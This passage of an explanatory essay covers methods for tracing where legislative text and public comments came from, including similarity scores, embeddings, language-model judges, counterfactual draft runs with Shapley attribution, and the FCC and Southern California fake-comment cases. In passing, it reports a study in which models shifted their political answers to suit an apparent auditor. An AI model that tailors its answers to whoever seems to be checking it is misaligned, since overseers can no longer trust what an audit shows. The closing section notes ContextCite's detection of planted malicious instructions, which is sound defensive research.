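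These cut-offs suit researchers who screen hundreds of thousands of bills and would otherwise get too many false matches. An auditor with one provision and a short list of suspected sources can set the cut-off much lower and read every match. But at that level, the score alone means very little. The average score across Linder and colleagues' 225 million pairs was 21.8, almost the same as the exemption's 22. The exemption stands out because it puts an electrical threshold in a water bill, which someone would notice only by reading it.

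### What the searches found in real bills

The Affordable Care Act was a good test because its official history is nearly useless for tracing its contents. The bill that became the act began as a six-page proposal on mortgage help for military personnel, and the Senate replaced its text with a 906-page health law. Wilkerson and colleagues compared the law with 28,891 versions of 11,081 bills from the same Congress. Of the law's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 bills introduced earlier, only four of which became law on their own. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of those 204 bills, though every Republican in Congress opposed the act.

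One match was a requirement that employers give nursing mothers break time and a private place to express milk. An earlier Senate bill by Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, contained nearly the same rule. The matching passage covered 59% of the section in Merkley's bill and 55% of the section in the act, so a comparison of the two whole sections could have missed it. Carolyn Maloney, who had sponsored an identical bill in the House, confirmed the connection on her website. The Congressional Research Service, which lists related bills for each law, had listed neither bill. Five of the 13 bills it did list were not sources of anything in the act.

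Searches of state bills have found large-scale copying. *The Legislative Influence Detector* (2016), the paper about the tool, reports 45,405 cases of text reuse between bills and 14,137 between model legislation and bills. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *They copied bills from corporations. These lawmakers say that’s OK*, the 2019 investigation found more than 10,000 bills that lawmakers had largely copied from models. Just over 20% of these bills became law. The reporters estimated that lawmakers had probably copied another 10,000 bills that scored below 80, so the published total depends heavily on the cut-off. It also leaves out bills that took an idea from a model but reworded it.

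Other researchers have asked whether states borrow more from interest groups or from each other. Garrett and Jansa (2015), in *Interest Group Influence in Policy Diffusion Networks*, studied laws that restrict insurance coverage of abortion and laws that widen the right to use force in self-defence. They linked each state's law to the state law or model bill it most resembled. In both of the resulting networks, an interest group's model bill was the most central text. LaCombe, Audero and Spicka (2025), in *Model Legislation and the Diffusion of LGBTQ Policies*, found extensive borrowing from interest groups and other states in bans on gender-affirming care and conversion therapy. Interest groups were more central to the spread of the bans on gender-affirming care.

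Copying was rarer in Pham and colleagues' collection of 1,804 state and federal bills about AI, which legislators introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025:

| Author of the model bill | Similar bills, 2023 | Similar bills, 2024 | Similar bills, 2025 (to April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Workday, a human resources software company | 3 | 5 | 1 |
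| American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group | 0 | 2 | 2 |

These are at most 25 bills, or 1.4% of the collection. But the researchers looked for only three model texts, so the figure is a poor guide to how much AI legislation comes from outside groups. Their results also depend on the rule used to count a match. The news site The Record had linked six state bills to Workday's text. Pham and colleagues mostly agreed, but one of the six, from Connecticut, missed their cut-off. They also found an Oklahoma bill that The Record had not mentioned.

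### Which text came first

A match doesn't show which text copied the other, so the auditor has to find out when each text existed. Wilkerson and colleagues counted only bills from before December 24, 2009, when the Senate passed the final version of the health law. They could be fairly confident about the direction of copying, because the bill that became the law contained nothing about health care until the Senate replaced its text. Most bills, however, circulate for months or years before they pass, and other legislators can copy from them during that time.

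Publication dates can be misleading because groups often share model bills privately. Workday's text became public in March 2024, when The Record reported on it, but three of the similar bills date from 2023. Pham and colleagues couldn't tell whether legislators had received the text privately or whether some of those bills had influenced it. The Lawyers' Committee released its model in December 2023, and four similar bills date from that year, so the same doubt probably applies to at least some of them.

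If the association published its model bill a month after the aide produced the invented draft, the auditor couldn't rule the association out as a source, because it might have sent the text to the vendor or the legislator's office earlier. Emails, file histories and earlier versions of the model bill would be better evidence than the date on the association's website.

Shared mistakes can also help identify copied language. Hansen and colleagues describe a Missouri bill that the governor vetoed because it referred to the wrong federal statute, an error legislators had copied from an ALEC model bill. Two drafters can easily write the same sensible sentence independently, but they are much less likely to make the same odd mistake. In the invented draft, a reference to a definition that exists only in the association's bill would be stronger evidence of copying than the whole exemption.

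### From a match to influence

Even when the direction is clear, the best match may not be the source. In 2015 Wisconsin banned most abortions after the 19th week of pregnancy, and the detector's top match for the bill was a Louisiana bill from 2012. But University of Chicago Magazine's *Data match* reports that the text was also nearly identical to a well-known Texas bill and to 72 others, from 41 state legislatures in all. Wisconsin's drafters could have used any of these bills or a common source.

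The self-defence laws raise a similar problem. *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* (Jansa and Garrett, 2015) reports a cosine similarity of 0.948 between Oklahoma's 2011 law and ALEC's 2005 model bill. Hansen and colleagues put the Oklahoma law's similarity to Florida's 2005 law at 0.88. If both teams prepared the texts in the same way, the higher figure suggests that Oklahoma worked from ALEC's version. But Florida passed its law before ALEC began to promote the model, so the policy may have come from a legislature and then spread through a lobby group. The invented exemption could have moved in the opposite direction, from the association's bill into several state statutes and from one of those into the vendor's library. The tool would then have copied a public law rather than the association's document.

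Two bills can share standard legal phrases without copying. Before relying on the exemption as evidence of copying, the auditor could count how many unrelated bills contain each part of it. "Exempt from the reporting requirements" is likely to be common, while "less than 50 megawatts" is probably rare in water law and therefore better evidence. It would be much weaker evidence if electricity regulators routinely use 50 megawatts to separate small sites from large ones, because two drafters could then have picked the number independently.

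A missing source can make borrowed text look original, or make an intermediate copy look like the origin. *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws* (2016) presents LobbyBack, a program that tries to fill such gaps by finding groups of bills with text in common and reconstructing a standard version of the shared passages. In tests, it accurately reproduced known model bills. In the invented case, LobbyBack might show that a dozen states' exemptions are similar enough to suggest a common original, but it could not identify who wrote it. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a draft is original, because the source may be private or an AI model may have reworded it.

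The hardest objection to answer is that lawmakers may copy a model bill because they already agree with it. LaCombe and colleagues found that states borrow mostly from states with similar party control, ideology and legislative resources. Linder and colleagues found the most text reuse between ideologically similar sponsors, and took this as a sign that their measure works. But we would expect the same pattern if legislators first decided what they wanted and then looked for existing text to match. In that case, the interest group would have saved them drafting work, but the policy would have been much the same without it.

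Legislators who copy a bill's language may have their own reasons for wanting the law. According to LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, U.S. Senator Warren Magnuson was looking for an issue to champion after a hard re-election campaign in 1962. He chaired the committee where a car safety bill by a junior senator, Abraham Ribicoff, had stalled. The next year Magnuson introduced a new bill with much of Ribicoff's language and got it passed.

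Agreement doesn't explain every copied bill. The Center for Public Integrity reports that when the 2019 investigation's reporters asked sponsors about copied bills, a quarter couldn't recall where the idea had come from, and several hadn't known that a special interest group wrote the text. Others defended the practice, including James Sanders, a Democratic state senator in New York, who said that legislators shouldn't spend all their time "creating the wheel".

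Hansen and colleagues also found that legislatures with fewer resources copy more. They studied nearly 400 bills on 12 policies and scored each new law from 0 to 100 by its similarity to the closest earlier one. Their model predicts a score about 21 points lower in California, whose legislature has the most resources, than in New Hampshire, whose legislature has the fewest. Staff and time should matter much less if legislators copied text only because they agreed with it. Legislators who are short of time may accept details they would have changed if they had looked.

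The same study found that laws are about nine points more similar to each other on issues for which an interest group has written a model bill. This could mean that model bills influence legislation, or that groups tend to write them on issues where states were going to pass similar laws anyway. Wilkerson and colleagues write that text reuse methods "cannot establish causality", and that their own claims of influence rested on assumptions and contextual evidence.

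In the invented case, the auditor could look for that kind of evidence in what the legislator said or wrote before the draft existed. A speech promising to protect small operators would suggest that the legislator would have included an exemption anyway, though probably not that it had to stop at 50 megawatts. If the legislator had promised that every data centre would have to report, the association's text would appear to have had much more influence.

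Changes to copied text can also show that someone read it. Oklahoma's legislators took most of Florida's self-defence law but extended it to people who use deadly force at work, so they had evidently thought about whom it should protect. If the draft had the association's sentence with 20 megawatts in place of 50, an auditor might conclude that someone in the office had considered the number. That conclusion is less safe if the office used an AI tool, because a model can change a word or a threshold without being asked.

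## Tracing a proposal after a model has reworded it

Suppose the drafting tool in the invented case had written the exemption as "reporting duties apply only to facilities of 50 megawatts or more". Sites below 50 megawatts would still be exempt, but the Smith-Waterman alignment score against the association's model bill would fall from 16 to 4, because only "50 megawatts" would still match, at two points a word. "Reporting" is also in both texts, but it comes before the number in one and after it in the other, so it can't be matched as well. The cosine similarity of the word counts would fall from 0.86 to 3/11, or about 0.27.

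Lowering the cut-off won't help, because "of the" also scores 4, and a search that caught this match would match almost any two bills in English. Lobbyists and aides could always paraphrase, but that takes effort, and the thousands of copied state bills suggest that many didn't bother. A language model may reword a source even if nobody wants to hide it. An auditor then has to compare what the texts mean or what they require.

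### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a passage's meaning, which lets a program compare passages that share no words. The list comes from a neural network trained to produce similar lists for passages with similar meanings. The auditor splits the draft and the possible sources into provisions, runs each one through the same network, calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of draft and source provisions, and reads the pairs with the highest scores. The formula is the same as for word counts, but uses the numbers in the embeddings instead of the counts.

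The reworded exemption would probably score high against the association's version. Unfortunately, so might an exemption for sites below 10 megawatts, or a rule that made only the small sites report. Schuhmann, Rabby and colleagues (2025), in *Project Alexandria*, tested how much factual detail embeddings keep. They took abstracts of scientific papers and compared each with several other texts, using an embedding model called BGE-M3:

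| Text compared with the original abstract | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Random words | 0.45 |
| An unrelated abstract | 0.47 |
| A structured list of the abstract's facts | 0.82 |
| The abstract with its words in scrambled order | 0.89 |
| The abstract itself | 1.00 |

A scrambled abstract keeps its vocabulary but loses its claims, yet it scored higher than a list of the actual facts. Part of that gap may come from format, since the list looks more like computer data than prose. The result is still worrying for anyone comparing statutes, where word order determines who owes a duty to whom. Unrelated texts score about 0.47 on this scale, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that two provisions are 60% the same.

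These tests covered one embedding model and no legislation, and other models may handle word order better. For now, embeddings are useful for cutting ten thousand provisions down to fifty that a person can read, but they are a poor basis for deciding that one of the fifty is the source.

Detectors trained to recognise paraphrase can beat human readers, but their accuracy depends heavily on the kind of text. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, trained models on labelled types of rewording. The models identified paraphrased plagiarism of Wikipedia with 89.6% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for people. On scientific papers, the models' accuracy was 66.5% and people's was 55.7%. Because the models' accuracy differed so much between Wikipedia and scientific papers, neither figure can be taken as their accuracy on bills.

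### Asking a language model to judge

A language model can read two passages and say whether they frame a problem in the same way or propose the same solution. Bosley, Esterling and Park (2026), in *From Debate to Statute*, used one to study whether testimony at a congressional hearing had affected a bill. They chose H.R. 3053, a 2017 bill on nuclear waste, and compared the version its sponsor introduced with the version that came out of committee. The hearing took place between the two. Their method has five steps:

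1. An ordinary program lists every difference between the two versions. It found 11.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, groups these into distinct policy changes, of which there were nine.
3. The model reads each speech from the hearing and marks which changes it is relevant to. With 112 speeches and nine changes there were 1,008 possible pairs, and the model kept 96.
4. For each change, the model reads all the relevant speeches together. It writes an account of how the idea developed, then scores each speech from 0 to 3 on how early it raised the idea, how much it added, and how closely the change matches it.
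5. Where there is any match, the model picks the route by which the speech may have affected the text.

The researchers multiply the three scores, so a speech can get at most 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and a zero on any scale makes the total zero. The whole procedure costs five to ten cents per hearing and bill.

Of the 82 pairs with some match, the model classified 45 (54.9%) as problem framing, meaning that the bill adopted the way the speech had described the issue. It classified 15 as proposed solutions, 15 as technical details such as numbers and thresholds, and six as broader conceptual frameworks. Only one pair (1.2%) used nearly the same words, so an alignment search would probably have missed the other 81.

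It is not yet clear whether those 81 are real, because Bosley and colleagues have not compared the model's scores with those of human coders. They call the study a proof of concept. Their paper also contradicts itself. A witness named Tubb received the full 27 points for proposing an exception that the bill adopted, but one table lists Tubb under the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and another under Southern Company, an electric utility. Another speaker, Palmer, scored 18 for a rule that the energy secretary must notify Congress, although according to the appendix no witness explicitly called for one. It is unclear whether the model or the researchers introduced these errors. An auditor who listed a witness under the wrong organization would credit a provision to the wrong interest.

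The instructions may also have biased the model toward finding influence. Before scoring anything, it had to answer "What is the story of influence here?", which presupposes there is one. The model could also credit only the speeches it was given. If the committee had taken an idea from a lobbyist's phone call, the model would probably have given the points to the most similar speech.

In the invented case, the auditor could ask a more neutral question, such as whether two provisions impose the same duties on the same sites. Hiding which text is the suspected source would help, as would including texts that can't be the source, such as bills written after the draft. If the model scores those just as high, its score for the association's bill is very weak evidence that the bill was the source.

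### Comparing provisions in a table

The third approach ignores style and compares what each text would do. The auditor, or a model the auditor supervises, extracts from every provision who must act, above which threshold, and with which definitions, exceptions and penalties. The entries are then put into a common form, so that "Sites below 50 megawatts are exempt" and "duties apply only at 50 megawatts or more" both become "covered if capacity ≥ 50 MW". This step requires care, because "more than 50 megawatts" would leave out a site of exactly 50.

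With some further invented details, the result might look like this:

| Element | Association's model bill | Reworded draft | Another state's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered sites | ≥ 50 MW | ≥ 50 MW | ≥ 50 MW |
| Meaning of "capacity" | Contracted grid connection | Contracted grid connection | Installed equipment |
| Exception | Sites using recycled water | None | Sites using recycled water |
| Penalty | $500 a day | $5,000 a day | $5,000 a day |

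The threshold fits both possible sources, so it doesn't distinguish them. The definition of capacity points to the association, and the penalty points to the other state or to an independent choice. A single similarity score for the whole bill would have hidden the possibility that the draft combines several sources.

The closest evidence on how well models do such extraction comes from Schuhmann and colleagues' work on scientific papers. They had a model turn each passage into a list of things, their attributes and their relationships, with instructions not to copy the wording. They then put multiple-choice questions to models that had the original text, only the list, or neither. On medical abstracts, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.2% with the text, 93.4% with the list and 42.3% with neither, so the list preserved about 93% of the benefit of having the text. On long medical papers, the lists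 preserved between 74% and 91% of the benefit across three models. The lists shared few five-word sequences with the originals, which suits an audit method meant to ignore wording.

Bills may be harder because a definition in section 2 can change what a threshold in section 9 means, and a program that works through the text paragraph by paragraph can miss the connection. Losing one "not" or "except" can also reverse a rule. Schuhmann and colleagues accept that automated extraction can introduce inaccuracies and want human checks on critical statements. With a single bill, a person can and should check every row of the table against the text.

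### Why an odd detail is better evidence than a shared theme

Once the table shows what the texts have in common, the auditor has to decide how much each shared element proves. One way to measure this is a ratio:

strength = P(element appears | the draft drew on the model bill) / P(element appears | it did not)

If 90% of drafts based on the association's bill would include some exemption for small sites, and 60% of drafts written without it would too, the ratio is 1.5, which is only weak evidence that a draft was based on the bill. If an exact limit of 50 megawatts would appear in 75% of drafts based on the bill and 3% of the others, the ratio is 25. If the bill's limit were 47 megawatts instead, and would still appear in 75% of drafts based on it but in perhaps one in a thousand of the others, the ratio would be 750.

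Most of the difference comes from the denominator, because unconnected drafters rarely choose the same arbitrary number or make the same odd mistake. Fifty is only moderately arbitrary, since people tend to pick round numbers. The nuclear waste study has a similar case, a ten-year limit that many people would suggest. Bosley and colleagues credit Tubb with the limit, which the bill adopted, but their appendix traces it to several witnesses who discussed how long storage contracts usually last.

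*Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, an analysis of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025, likewise attributes much of their resemblance to shared meaning, institutional habit and political signalling. It found that states rarely copied each other's text, and that the copying was mostly confined to definitions. The definition of capacity in the invented table therefore deserves more attention than the idea of sparing small operators.

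### When two drafts agree without contact

AI drafting adds another way for texts to match. Two people who give the same model similar requests can get the same provision without seeing each other's drafts, because the model's output probabilities are similar for both requests. If the association's staff had also used that model to write their bill, the model's tendencies could explain the exemption in both texts. Comparing the texts' dates would not help trace the exemption, since neither text would be a copy of the other.

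How alike independent AI drafts of bills tend to be is not well established, and it surely varies with the topic and the model. The auditor can measure it for the case at hand by generating many drafts without the suspected source:

1. Use the same model version, settings and system prompt as the original draft, as far as anyone can find them out.
2. Remove the association's bill and any known copies from the tool's library, and switch off web search.
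3. Write several versions of the request, because the exact wording may be lost and could affect the result.
4. Generate a few hundred drafts.
5. Extract the provisions in the same way as for the real draft, and count how often each element appears.

The results for 200 drafts might be:

| Element | Drafts that contain it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any exemption based on size | 120 | 60% |
| A threshold in megawatts | 38 | 19% |
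| A threshold of exactly 50 megawatts | 6 | 3% |

These figures would give the auditor the denominator of the ratio, which would otherwise be a guess. In this example, the auditor can learn a good deal about the association from the number but almost nothing from the size exemption. Only six drafts contained 50 megawatts, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%, and the ratio of 25 might really be about 12. Even if none of the 200 drafts had contained the number, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

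The strength of a match as evidence also depends on how the auditor found it. If 40 offices used the tool for similar bills and each draft had a 3% chance of containing the 50-megawatt limit, there would be a 70% chance of finding it in at least one. A single match reported by a journalist who had searched all 40 would therefore be unremarkable. The 3% figure applies only if the auditor chose this bill before looking for the limit.

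The same drafts can calibrate the other methods. If drafts generated without the association's bill score between 0.80 and 0.88 in embedding similarity to it, a score of 0.86 for the real draft is no evidence of copying. A language model's judgments also need to be tested on these drafts.

Even if the provision appears in many control drafts, the association's bill could still be its source, because the model may have learned from that bill in training. The control measures only how often the tool produces the provision without being given the bill. Returning the bill to the library and rerunning the request is a separate experiment. The control also can't rule out that the aide had their own reason to choose 50.

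### The net neutrality comments of 2017

Organisers of mass comment campaigns sometimes vary the wording so that letters from one source look like the views of many people. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, received about 22 million public comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. According to Pew Research Center (2017), only 6% of the comments were unique, and the seven most common texts made up 38% of them.

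*More than a million pro-repeal net neutrality comments were likely faked* (HackerNoon, 2017) describes how Jeff Kao, a data scientist, found a group of related comments that counting exact copies would miss. After removing exact duplicates, Kao had 2,955,182 texts left. Kao represented each one by the average of its words' vectors, a simple form of embedding, and used a program to group texts with similar meanings. The largest group in favour of repeal contained 1.3 million comments that differed in wording but had the same tone and argument. Lining up their words showed that somebody had written one template and used a mail-merge program to swap in synonyms at each position.

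*Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020) shows that a template with six slots and two to five options for each can produce 3 × 2 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 4 = 1,440 versions. An average of word vectors ignores word order, so it would give a scrambled comment the same position as the original. This did little harm here because Kao used the averages only to find the group of comments, and the reconstructed template was the evidence that they had a common origin.

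The template didn't show who was behind it or whether the people named had agreed to the comments. *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* points out that a fill-in-the-blanks comment isn't necessarily fraudulent if a real person chose the words and signed it.

BuzzFeed News reporters used records to answer both questions. *The New Way To Hack Democracy* recounts how the FCC refused their request for server logs. But the agency had let campaigns upload comments in bulk, and the reporters obtained files that identified many of the uploaders. One batch of 1.9 million comments came from Shane Cory, the founder of the political consultancy Media Bridge, and included the comments that Kao had found.

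The reporters then checked large samples of the email addresses against a website that lists the victims of data breaches. In Cory's batch, 94% belonged to people affected by one breach. Media Bridge replied that a high match rate is a sign of valid data, because most Americans appear in some breached database. However, no other major uploader's comments overlapped with that breach by more than 50%. A check of 100 comments also found personal details exactly as they appeared in the stolen files, including a street address with underscores in place of spaces. Like a 47-megawatt threshold, the underscores are persuasive because it is hard to see how they would have got there without copying.

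The reporters used interviews and documents to trace the rest of the chain. Cory had hired LCX Digital, an advertising firm, to find commenters. Jeremy Singer-Vine, one of the reporters, told the Center for Public Integrity that LCX had left very little trace online, so the team interviewed former employees and business partners and went through old web pages and business filings. They also found a sworn deposition in which one of the firm's founders called it "completely fraudulent". Cory was working for the political strategist Ralph Reed, who was working for Broadband for America, an industry group. Media Bridge denied any fraud, and Reed's lawyer said that vendors had given assurances about checking names and addresses.

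The New York attorney general, whose office could issue subpoenas, reached similar conclusions in 2021. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that the office found a campaign funded by the broadband industry had submitted millions of fake comments. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* puts the number at more than 8.5 million and adds that the investigators had no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew of the fraud. So the funders' wish for repeal is well documented, but what they knew about the methods remains unclear.

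The reporters started from the 1.3 million suspicious comments that text analysis had picked out. They got all the names of the people and companies from records and interviews.

### The comments to Southern California's air regulator

Text mattered less in a campaign that reporters uncovered in 2026. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, had considered fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan, and in June 2025 its board rejected the plan 7 to 5.

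The number of emails was suspicious, since most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. A spokesperson told Planning Magazine (*Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*) that an internal review of language patterns and metadata had added to the agency's doubts. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that staff noticed, among other things, an email thanking the agency's director for opposing a rule the agency had written. Several other emails carried different people's names but came from a single address at CiviClick, a company that sells advocacy software. That address identified the sender much more directly than comparing the letters could have.

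Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which carries the original Los Angeles Times report, explains how reporters traced the comments. They read documents from public records requests, and agency staff confirmed that the comments came through CiviClick. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, was an unusually helpful source because he had taken credit for the campaign in a sponsored magazine article.

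Klink didn't answer questions about who had paid. Klink is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. This is a reason to investigate the gas company, but it doesn't show that the company ordered the emails.

It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the comments. CiviClick advertises AI tools that help write letters, and the headline on Government Technology's version calls the comments "AI-generated", but the article says it isn't clear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive later told Takemura that the company hadn't used AI for this campaign. The agency never reached a firm conclusion.

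The agency contacted 172 of the people named to find out whether they had consented. Five replied. Two confirmed their messages, and three knew nothing about them. The replies suggest that some messages were sent without the person's knowledge, but they are too few to show how many. Even if the five were a random sample, the share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. But the board had other reasons to hesitate. Klink says almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court.

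Financial records also helped in a similar dispute in the San Francisco Bay Area. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that at least 85 letters against a rule on gas water heaters came from a software company that uses AI, and that the Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid for them. Lobbying disclosures showed that Chevron, a member of the council, gave it about $150,000 in the quarter when it was campaigning on the issue. Comparing the letters could not have revealed that payment. But the council wouldn't say what the money was for, so the disclosures don't show that Chevron paid for the letters or influenced their arguments.

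## Rerunning the draft with one influence changed at a time

Control drafts generated without the association's bill show how often the invented exemption turns up anyway. To find out what the bill added, the auditor has to generate the drafts again with the bill included and everything else the same. Regenerating a draft with one input changed is called a counterfactual run. Unlike a text comparison, it tests whether a document makes the exemption more likely, and it works even if the model rewords the document completely.

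### Setting up the runs

Suppose the vendor cooperates, and its system prompt turns out to include a line about sparing small operators from paperwork. The library search also gave the model the association's bill. The auditor now has two suspects and could test them like this:

1. Before generating anything, write down the provision to look for. Here it is any rule that frees sites below 50 megawatts from reporting, however the draft words it.
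2. Fix the model version, the settings and the aide's exact request.
3. Prepare four versions of the inputs, with neither suspect, only the vendor's line, only the association's bill, and both.
4. Generate 100 drafts from each version, each in a new conversation.
5. Shuffle the 400 drafts and give them to two coders who don't know which version produced which draft.
6. Settle the coders' disagreements before revealing the versions, then count.

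Choosing the provision in advance matters because a bill has so many. If an auditor compared 40 provisions across two sets of drafts at the usual 5% significance level, about two would seem to differ by chance alone.

The request has to stay fixed because models respond to cues about who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models answered more like Democrats than Republicans under the usual test prompts, but adjusted their answers to the person who seemed to be asking. An auditor who types "I am checking this tool for industry bias" is no longer testing the request the aide made.

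Removing an input can also change more than the auditor intended. Deleting the vendor's whole system prompt would remove its formatting rules too, so it is better to delete only the line about small operators. If the auditor removes the association's bill from the library, the search may return the next best match, which could be a state law that copied the exemption. The auditor should check what the search returned in every run, and could put a neutral document of similar length in the bill's place.

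### A worked example with two inputs

In the invented test, the exemption appears in these shares of the drafts:

| | Without the association's bill | With the association's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Without the vendor's line | 10% | 40% |
| With the vendor's line | 20% | 80% |

The vendor's line alone adds 10 percentage points and the bill alone adds 30. If the two effects simply added up, drafts with both inputs would contain the exemption 50% of the time. The actual figure is 80%, and the difference is the interaction:

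interaction = 80 − 20 − 40 + 10 = 30 points

Perhaps the line leads the model to include an exemption, and the model copies one from the bill. The counts fit this explanation, but they also fit others.

Because of the interaction, the bill's contribution depends on what is already there. It adds 30 points without the vendor's line and 60 points with it. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, deals with this by averaging an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. With two inputs there are two orders:

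vendor's line = ½ × [(20 − 10) + (80 − 40)] = 25 points

association's bill = ½ × [(40 − 10) + (80 − 20)] = 45 points

Together they account for the full 70-point rise, from 10% to 80%. The method in effect gives each input half of the 30-point interaction. This equal split is a convention, and the data can't show that it is fair. Someone who thinks the vendor should have checked its own library might assign all 30 points to the vendor.

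The same averaging gives a sensible answer when the outcome is overdetermined. If either input alone would guarantee the exemption, each gets a Shapley value of 50 points.

The Shapley value may be the wrong measure for the actual bill, though, because the aide's draft came from a tool that had both inputs. The exemption appears in 80% of drafts written with both inputs and 20% of those written without the association's document. So out of every 80 drafts that contain the exemption, at least 60 would have lacked it without the document, which means there is at least a 75% chance that the exemption in the aide's draft depended on it. The same calculation for the vendor's line gives at least 50%. These figures add up to more than 100% because many of the drafts needed both inputs to include the exemption.

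Each added input doubles the number of versions. Ten inputs would need 1,024 versions, or 102,400 drafts at 100 per version, so the auditor will usually have to group the inputs. Dividing the credit by a simple rule is a poor substitute for running the versions. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) tested such rules on AI summaries of eight product reviews at a time. Equal shares differed from the Shapley values by more than 150% on average, and shares based on each review's relevance differed by more than 30%.

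### Sampling error and the remaining 10%

With 100 drafts per version, the standard error of a share p is √(p(1 − p)/100). That is 3 points for the 10% figure, 4 points for 20% and 80%, and 4.9 points for 40%. The interaction uses all four figures, so its standard error is √(3² + 4² + 4.9² + 4²), or about 8.1 points. The Shapley values have half that error. Multiplying by 1.96 gives these 95% intervals:

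| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total rise | 70 points | 60 to 80 |
| Interaction | 30 points | 14 to 46 |
| Vendor's line (Shapley) | 25 points | 17 to 33 |
| Association's bill (Shapley) | 45 points | 37 to 53 |

With only 25 drafts per version, the intervals would be twice as wide, and the auditor could not rule out an interaction of zero. The intervals account only for randomness in the software. If the aide retyped the request from memory or the coders misread some drafts, the real uncertainty is larger.

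The exemption still appears in 10% of drafts when both suspected inputs are absent. This could come from the wording of the request, another line in the system prompt, some other document, or the model's default tendency. The auditor can vary the first three in further runs. The 10% is a base rate, not a tenth of the responsibility for the bill. It means that up to one in eight of the exemptions in the drafts with both inputs might have appeared without them.

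### How much system prompts change

The largest comparison of hidden and visible instructions, *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025), concerns demographic information rather than bills. It tested whether a fact about the user has a different effect in the system prompt than in the user's message. The test covered 50 demographic groups, such as socialists, Christians and union leaders, and used a larger and a smaller commercial model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

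In the first task, the models wrote 200 words about every group for every kind of user, and a program scored how negative each description was. For each group described, the researchers took the gap between the most and least negative scores across users, then averaged the gaps. The table shows how much wider the average gap was when the user's identity was in the system prompt:

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
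|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Google | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| Anthropic | 0.227 | 0.335 |

When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists in reality "serve to maintain the status quo". When the user's message gave that information instead, the model described centrists neutrally, as people who draw on ideas from left and right.

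In the second task, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants. In five of the six models, naming the user's identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than naming it in the user's message. When the prompts only hinted at the identity through tastes and habits, the larger models' rankings moved further when the hints were in the user's message.

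The comparison changed two things at once. Besides giving the identity, the system prompt told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message said only "I am" followed by the identity. Some of the difference may therefore come from the extra instruction rather than the position. This matters less for the invented bill, because a vendor's system prompt consists of instructions anyway. The study is good evidence that text from a deployer can change the substance of an answer, but weaker evidence that the text's position is the reason.

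Neumann and colleagues also describe how these instructions build up in layers. The developer writes a base prompt, the deployer adds another, and other companies in between may add their own. Each usually sees only its own layer, so possibly nobody can see the full set. The invented vendor could hand over everything it has and still leave out the developer's layer. If that layer stays the same in all four versions of the test, it can't explain the differences between them, but it could account for some of the remaining 10%.

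Later results are mixed. Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, put 200 yes-or-no political questions to models whose system prompts assigned them a left-wing or right-wing role. Most models barely changed their answers, and adding stances on nine policy topics to the prompt made little difference, but GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and the small Gemma 2 model shifted markedly. Including four example questions with partisan answers in the user's message shifted answers more, mainly on economic issues and in larger, newer models. By contrast, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites work by Bućan and colleagues in which a persona in the system prompt, rather than the choice of model, determined the answer.

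Differences in format may explain part of the disagreement. A model has little room to slant a forced yes-or-no answer, but plenty to slant 200 words of prose and even more to slant a bill. None of these studies measured thresholds or exemptions in legislation, so an auditor can't use their effect sizes and has to test the tool the aide used.

### Tracing a sentence to passages in the supplied text

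An aide may upload a briefing pack with hundreds of sentences, too many to test in every combination. Context attribution methods estimate which of them led to a particular sentence in the output. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this in four steps:

1. Split the supplied text into sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them, and calculate how probable the model's original output sentence would now be. Repeat this with other random selections.
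3. Fit a simple equation that predicts the probability from which sentences were present, and that sets the weight of most sentences to zero.
4. Use the remaining weights as scores.

The equation has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

where p is the probability of the output sentence, v is 1 if a supplied sentence is present and 0 if it isn't, and w is that sentence's score. In one example, 32 rounds of removal were enough for a text of 98 sentences. When the researchers planted malicious instructions in the supplied text, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

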